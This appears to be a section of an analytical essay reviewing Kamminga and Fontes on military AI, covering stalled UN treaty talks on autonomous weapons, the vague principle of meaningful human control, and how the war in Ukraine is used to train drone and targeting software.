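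Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, gives a detailed account of how the text shrank, though he is not neutral, since he works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. Early in the week a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening every operative part of the proposal was in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed wording. The majority then gave up the protocol in favour of an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two on Saturday morning the draft still included a commitment to negotiate "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words too, and they were gone an hour and a half later.

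This largely confirms Kamminga's view of the major powers. It also shows that by 2026 most states were ready to start writing binding rules, but the major powers' consent was missing. UN officials were more hopeful than the campaigners. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief called the outcome a "significant achievement", while conceding that people could see the glass as half empty.

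Løvold concludes that governments serious about rules must now look outside the CCW. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel land mines is a precedent, since its supporters negotiated it separately after consensus talks had disappointed them. The United States, Russia and China never joined, yet the treaty made mines much less acceptable. But although the treaty is binding, Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving it, because they decided that mines were worth more to them given the threat from Russia. Kamminga's imagined critics raise the same threat when they talk about Russian tanks.

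Autonomous weapons would also be harder to police than mines, a difficulty Kamminga does not discuss. An inspector cannot tell by looking at a drone whether it will wait for an operator's approval before it attacks, and its owner could change that with a software update. A treaty may therefore do little to reassure a government that already suspects its rival of cheating, and Kamminga blames this suspicion for the race.

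### Half a sentence on human control

Kamminga mentions the principle of meaningful human control once, as an example of how the debate on autonomous weapons, despite its divisions, "shows that there is much common ground". He does not define the principle or say how much information or time a person needs for such control.

The common ground may be little more than a shared phrase. Two governments could both accept "meaningful human control" when one takes it to mean that a person approves every target, and the other that a commander need only choose an area and a two-hour period in which a swarm of drones may attack any armoured vehicle it finds. They could sign the same statement in Geneva and then each build weapons that the other would consider unacceptable. Even within the United States, the term "autonomous weapon" is disputed. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons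 Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons has exposed a lack of agreement on what the term means.

Kamminga recognises that disagreement over definitions is one of the core problems of AI ethics. He wants more research, more sharing of results and a wider group of like-minded countries. These steps would help governments that are confused about definitions, but research will not change the minds of some governments that prefer a vague term because a precise one would rule out a weapon they own or want.

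He also leaves open whether human control matters for software that only proposes targets, and he does not say whether the officer with the forty buildings is in control. The American principles cover such software because they apply to all of the department's AI, but the Geneva talks do not cover it.

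## What did he and Robin Fontes conclude from the war in Ukraine?

Fontes and Kamminga concluded that AI had not changed the character of war in Ukraine, but that armies and companies were using the country to develop the next kind of war. Their commentary appeared on 24 March 2023 in *National Defense*, the magazine of an American defence-industry association. One biographical note gives the year as 2024, which must be a mistake, because OODA Loop's *Ukraine is a Master Class in Cyber Defense* quoted the commentary little more than a year into the war.

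Fontes spent over 34 years in the US Army. Before her post at Army Cyber Command, she was the senior American defence official in India and led the multinational command that trained and equipped the Afghan army and police, so she and Kamminga both had experience with Afghanistan. She now advises defence startups. Her Institute for Security and Technology profile, *Maj. Gen. Robin L. Fontes*, also lists her on RAIN's advisory board, so both authors have ties to a firm that sells research on the industry they were describing.

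### A drone war is not yet an AI war

Journalists and officials had already called the conflict the first TikTok war, a technology war and the first full-scale drone war. Fontes and Kamminga objected that a drone war "is not immediately an AI war". A drone may be just a remote-controlled aircraft with a camera. A drone uses AI when software does some of the observing or deciding for the pilot.

The investor Kai-Fu Lee had called AI weapons the third revolution in warfare, after gunpowder and nuclear weapons. Fontes and Kamminga asked whether that revolution was under way in Ukraine, and answered "Not yet". They compared the war with hyperwar, mosaic warfare and the other visions that Kamminga had criticised in 2022 for leaving out ethics. They wrote that these visions all include a network that connects every sensor, weapon and unit on the battlefield. Ukraine had no network that complete.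 Fontes and Kamminga did not say how much of such a network a war would need to count as an AI war, so their answer is hard to disprove.

### Where they saw AI at work

Fontes and Kamminga thought AI was most widely used in geospatial intelligence, which means using images to work out what is happening where. Software searched satellite pictures and matched photos from social media to places on a map. Neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples, combined photos taken on the ground with drone video and satellite images. Foreign companies did much of this work, and the two considered their willingness to do it unprecedented. Planet Labs, BlackSky and Maxar supplied satellite images, some almost instantly, and Palantir supplied software for following troop movements and assessing damage.

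Both sides also used loitering munitions, which circle over an area until a target appears and then crash into it. Fontes and Kamminga credited these and other drones with some autonomy in "flight, targeting, and firing". These functions are ethically very different, since nobody objects to software that holds a drone steady in the wind, but software that picks the target raises the hardest question in the debate. Fontes and Kamminga also mentioned the DJI Mavic, a cheap Chinese camera drone that a pilot steers, which by their distinction belongs to the drone war.

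From March 2022 Ukraine's defence ministry used face recognition from the American company Clearview AI to identify dead soldiers, find Russian attackers and counter false information. Primer, another American company, analysed unencrypted Russian radio messages. Such software needed constant retraining to handle, for example, soldiers' slang for weapons. Fontes and Kamminga also cite an early analysis by Microsoft, which partly credited AI for Ukraine's defence against cyberattacks. Microsoft sells that kind of protection, and Fontes and Kamminga say only that it "may have" worked. But propagandists also used AI, to create faces for fake social media accounts.

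### How a long war improves software

Fontes and Kamminga think AI weapons differ from conventional ones because using them produces the data that improves them. Drone crews save their video, and people label what each frame shows, such as a tank or a trench. Engineers train a model on the labeled frames until it can find similar objects in new video. Units then use the new version at the front, and engineers learn from its new mistakes which examples they were missing. A long war allows hundreds of rounds of this, compared with perhaps a few in a short one.

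However, some of those rounds only stop the software from getting worse. CEPA, a Washington think tank, notes that Russian forces often add cages, improvised armour or camouflage to their vehicles, so a model trained on older pictures may no longer recognise a tank.

The war has produced an enormous amount of video, but much less of it has been annotated. OCHI, a Ukrainian non-profit, gathers video from more than 15,000 drone crews and has collected 2 million hours since 2022, according to its founder, cited by David Kirichenko in *Artificial Intelligence’s Growing Role in Modern Warfare*, a 2025 essay in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* that Avengers AI Labs, the defence ministry's training platform, has more than 5 million annotated frames. At 30 frames a second,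 5 million frames make about two days of continuous video. Annotators presumably choose varied frames, so the collection is worth more than that suggests, but footage still needs a great deal of work before it can be used for training.

Ukraine has since made this cycle a policy. In July 2025 Brave1, its state-backed defence-technology cluster, launched a scheme called "Test in Ukraine". Foreign companies train Ukrainian soldiers remotely, and the soldiers use the companies' drones, robots or lasers against Russian forces and send back performance data, according to Autonomy Global's *Ukraine War Becomes Live Test Bed for AI-Enabled Autonomous Weapons*. CEPA more cautiously describes the trials as taking place in conditions close to real combat.

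In March 2026 Ukraine also began opening its battlefield data to allies, as Reuters reported in *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models* (2026). Companies receive data for a particular task. For example, a firm that wants to shoot down Shaheds, the long-range attack drones that Russia launches at Ukraine, needs thousands of pictures of Shaheds but none of trenches. In August Britain became the first foreign partner to gain access to Avengers itself. Livingstone explains that British companies have to work inside a secure system and cannot download the data, which the ministry anonymises and releases only after a delay. In 2023 Fontes and Kamminga had written that other countries hesitated to give Ukraine their most advanced systems, partly for fear that the wrong people would get them. Ukraine now takes similar precautions with the data those countries want.

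It is harder to establish whether all this has made the weapons much better. Kirichenko writes that AI raised the strike accuracy of Ukraine's first-person-view drones, which pilots steer through a live video feed, from 30–50% to around 80%, but he gives no source or method. The 80% might count every drone launched or only those that got near a target, and better pilots may account for part of the gain. The comparison with a laboratory fails here because a laboratory researcher changes one thing at a time. At the front the pilots, the jamming and the enemy all change at once, so even when a system works, it may not be clear why.

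In 2025 the ministry said that Avengers could identify about 70% of enemy equipment in video and detect an object in 2.2 seconds, according to UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine’s Battlefield AI Do?*. Neither figure measures false alarms, such as when the software marks a tractor as a gun carrier, and those errors matter most for civilians.

### Does "not yet" still hold?

Drones now cause roughly 70–80% of casualties in the war, by Kirichenko's figure. But people still do most of the flying, as AsiaOne's *Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (2026) reported in June. AI often helps only with the last stretch, when software steers the drone into a target the pilot has picked, even if jamming cuts the radio link. Adding this software to a drone can cost as little as $25. It doesn't make the drone an autonomous weapon, because a person has chosen the target.

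Two reports describe drones that went further. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, said in June 2026 that about two years earlier ten quadcopters had flown to the front and attacked whatever they found there, with no link to an operator. In remarks reprinted in UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, he said crews then sent piloted drones to inspect the result and found that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats the story as unconfirmed, and it relies on the account of Kokhanovskyy, who sells drones. In August, Ruberry (2026) reported a Russian case in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*. It involved a small Nvidia computer, which Nvidia does not sell in Russia but resellers can supply. If both reports are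 right, autonomous weapons have killed people in this war, but a handful of deaths would not change the war's character.

Ukraine's defence ministry forbids fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify targets, although the country has no official policy on autonomous weapons as a class. The soldiers Kirichenko quotes want a person to stay involved. "Kasper", a drone pilot, accepts help from AI only after a human has identified the threat, and "Whiskas", from another brigade, thinks nobody should trust an algorithm with human lives. A Ukrainian commander said his pilots use only semi-autonomous systems and make the key decisions themselves, according to InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026). These are the views of only three men, and a commander talking to the press has good reason to stress restraint.

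Their view may also be hard to maintain. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the ministry's AI centre, expects that AI could eventually work faster than the people supervising it, who would then slow decisions down. Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that the human in the loop is already an illusion because operators are under constant pressure to defer to the machine.

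Ukraine's battlefield network is the bigger challenge to "not yet". Delta, the Ukrainian forces' digital map and command system, now detects enemy equipment automatically, and the ministry says this supports the targeting of more than 2,000 Russian assets a day. The Hudson Institute argues that such AI-supported networks have changed how Ukraine fights more than the drones have. Tsvok agrees that AI is already forming a "new paradigm", but he describes a single system linking weapons and data as a goal, and expects a "war of operating systems" in three to five years. Fontes and Kamminga are still right if an AI war is one in which machines choose most of the targets. But their own test is the networked battlefield, and Ukraine is much closer to that than it was in 2023, so "not yet" may not hold for long.

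### Far from the battlefield

Fontes and Kamminga also expected most military AI to be used "far removed from the battlefield", in cloud computing and data analysis for planning, logistics and preventive maintenance. They were largely right about what the software would do. CSIS's *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine* finds that Ukraine uses AI overwhelmingly in supporting roles, and the defence ministry is developing an AI system for recruitment and personnel. A defence source told Janes (2026) that Britain is also considering using the Avengers data for "decision support and target identification".

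They were less right about AI's distance from the fighting. Detection software in Delta works on video from the front, and a $25 guidance module travels on the drone itself. Distance is also a poor guide to what matters ethically. A forecast of spare parts and a list of targets might come from the same data centre, hundreds of kilometres from the fighting, but only the list helps officers decide whom to attack. Fontes and Kamminga group decision support, which includes such lists, with logistics, and this makes the lists sound more harmless than they are. Kamminga has made no known public statement on AI-assisted targeting in Gaza.

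### The "tragic paradox"

Kamminga and Fontes end their commentary with what they call a "tragic paradox". Each day that people die in Ukraine, AI systems gain data from a real battlefield, and the aim is "not to stop the suffering and end the war" but to fight the next one more effectively.

This is unfair to Ukraine, which uses the data to defend itself now. Models trained on pictures of Shaheds help to shoot them down. Ukraine also exchanges access to the data for help from abroad. In return for access to Avengers, Britain offered the work of its universities and technology companies. Britain also decided to let the missile-maker MBDA release classified information that Ukraine needs to assemble SCALP long-range missiles, which DroneXL (2026) considers part of the exchange.

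Fontes and Kamminga were right about foreign interest in the war, though. The American company Enabled Intelligence plans to train drone AI on 500,000 hours of footage from the war, according to Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*. The UK government's announcement, *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology*, describes a first trial project that combines Ukrainian data with buried fibre-optic cables to protect British bases from "protestors" and spies, rather than to prepare for a future war. The government suggests that prisons and airports could use it later. According to the Modern War Institute at West Point, Ukrainian officials now promote their country to allies as a "war lab for the future".

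Russia is also learning from the war. Its defence ministry is building a platform that gives drone developers access to combat data, and more than 40 organisations have joined, according to *Russia Turns Battlefield Footage Into Fuel for Training Military AI* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Ukraine could not escape the paradox by refusing to train its systems, because it would fall behind an invader that kept training its own. Ukraine's foreign partners have more choice. Britain, for example, could use the data for air defence but not against protesters.
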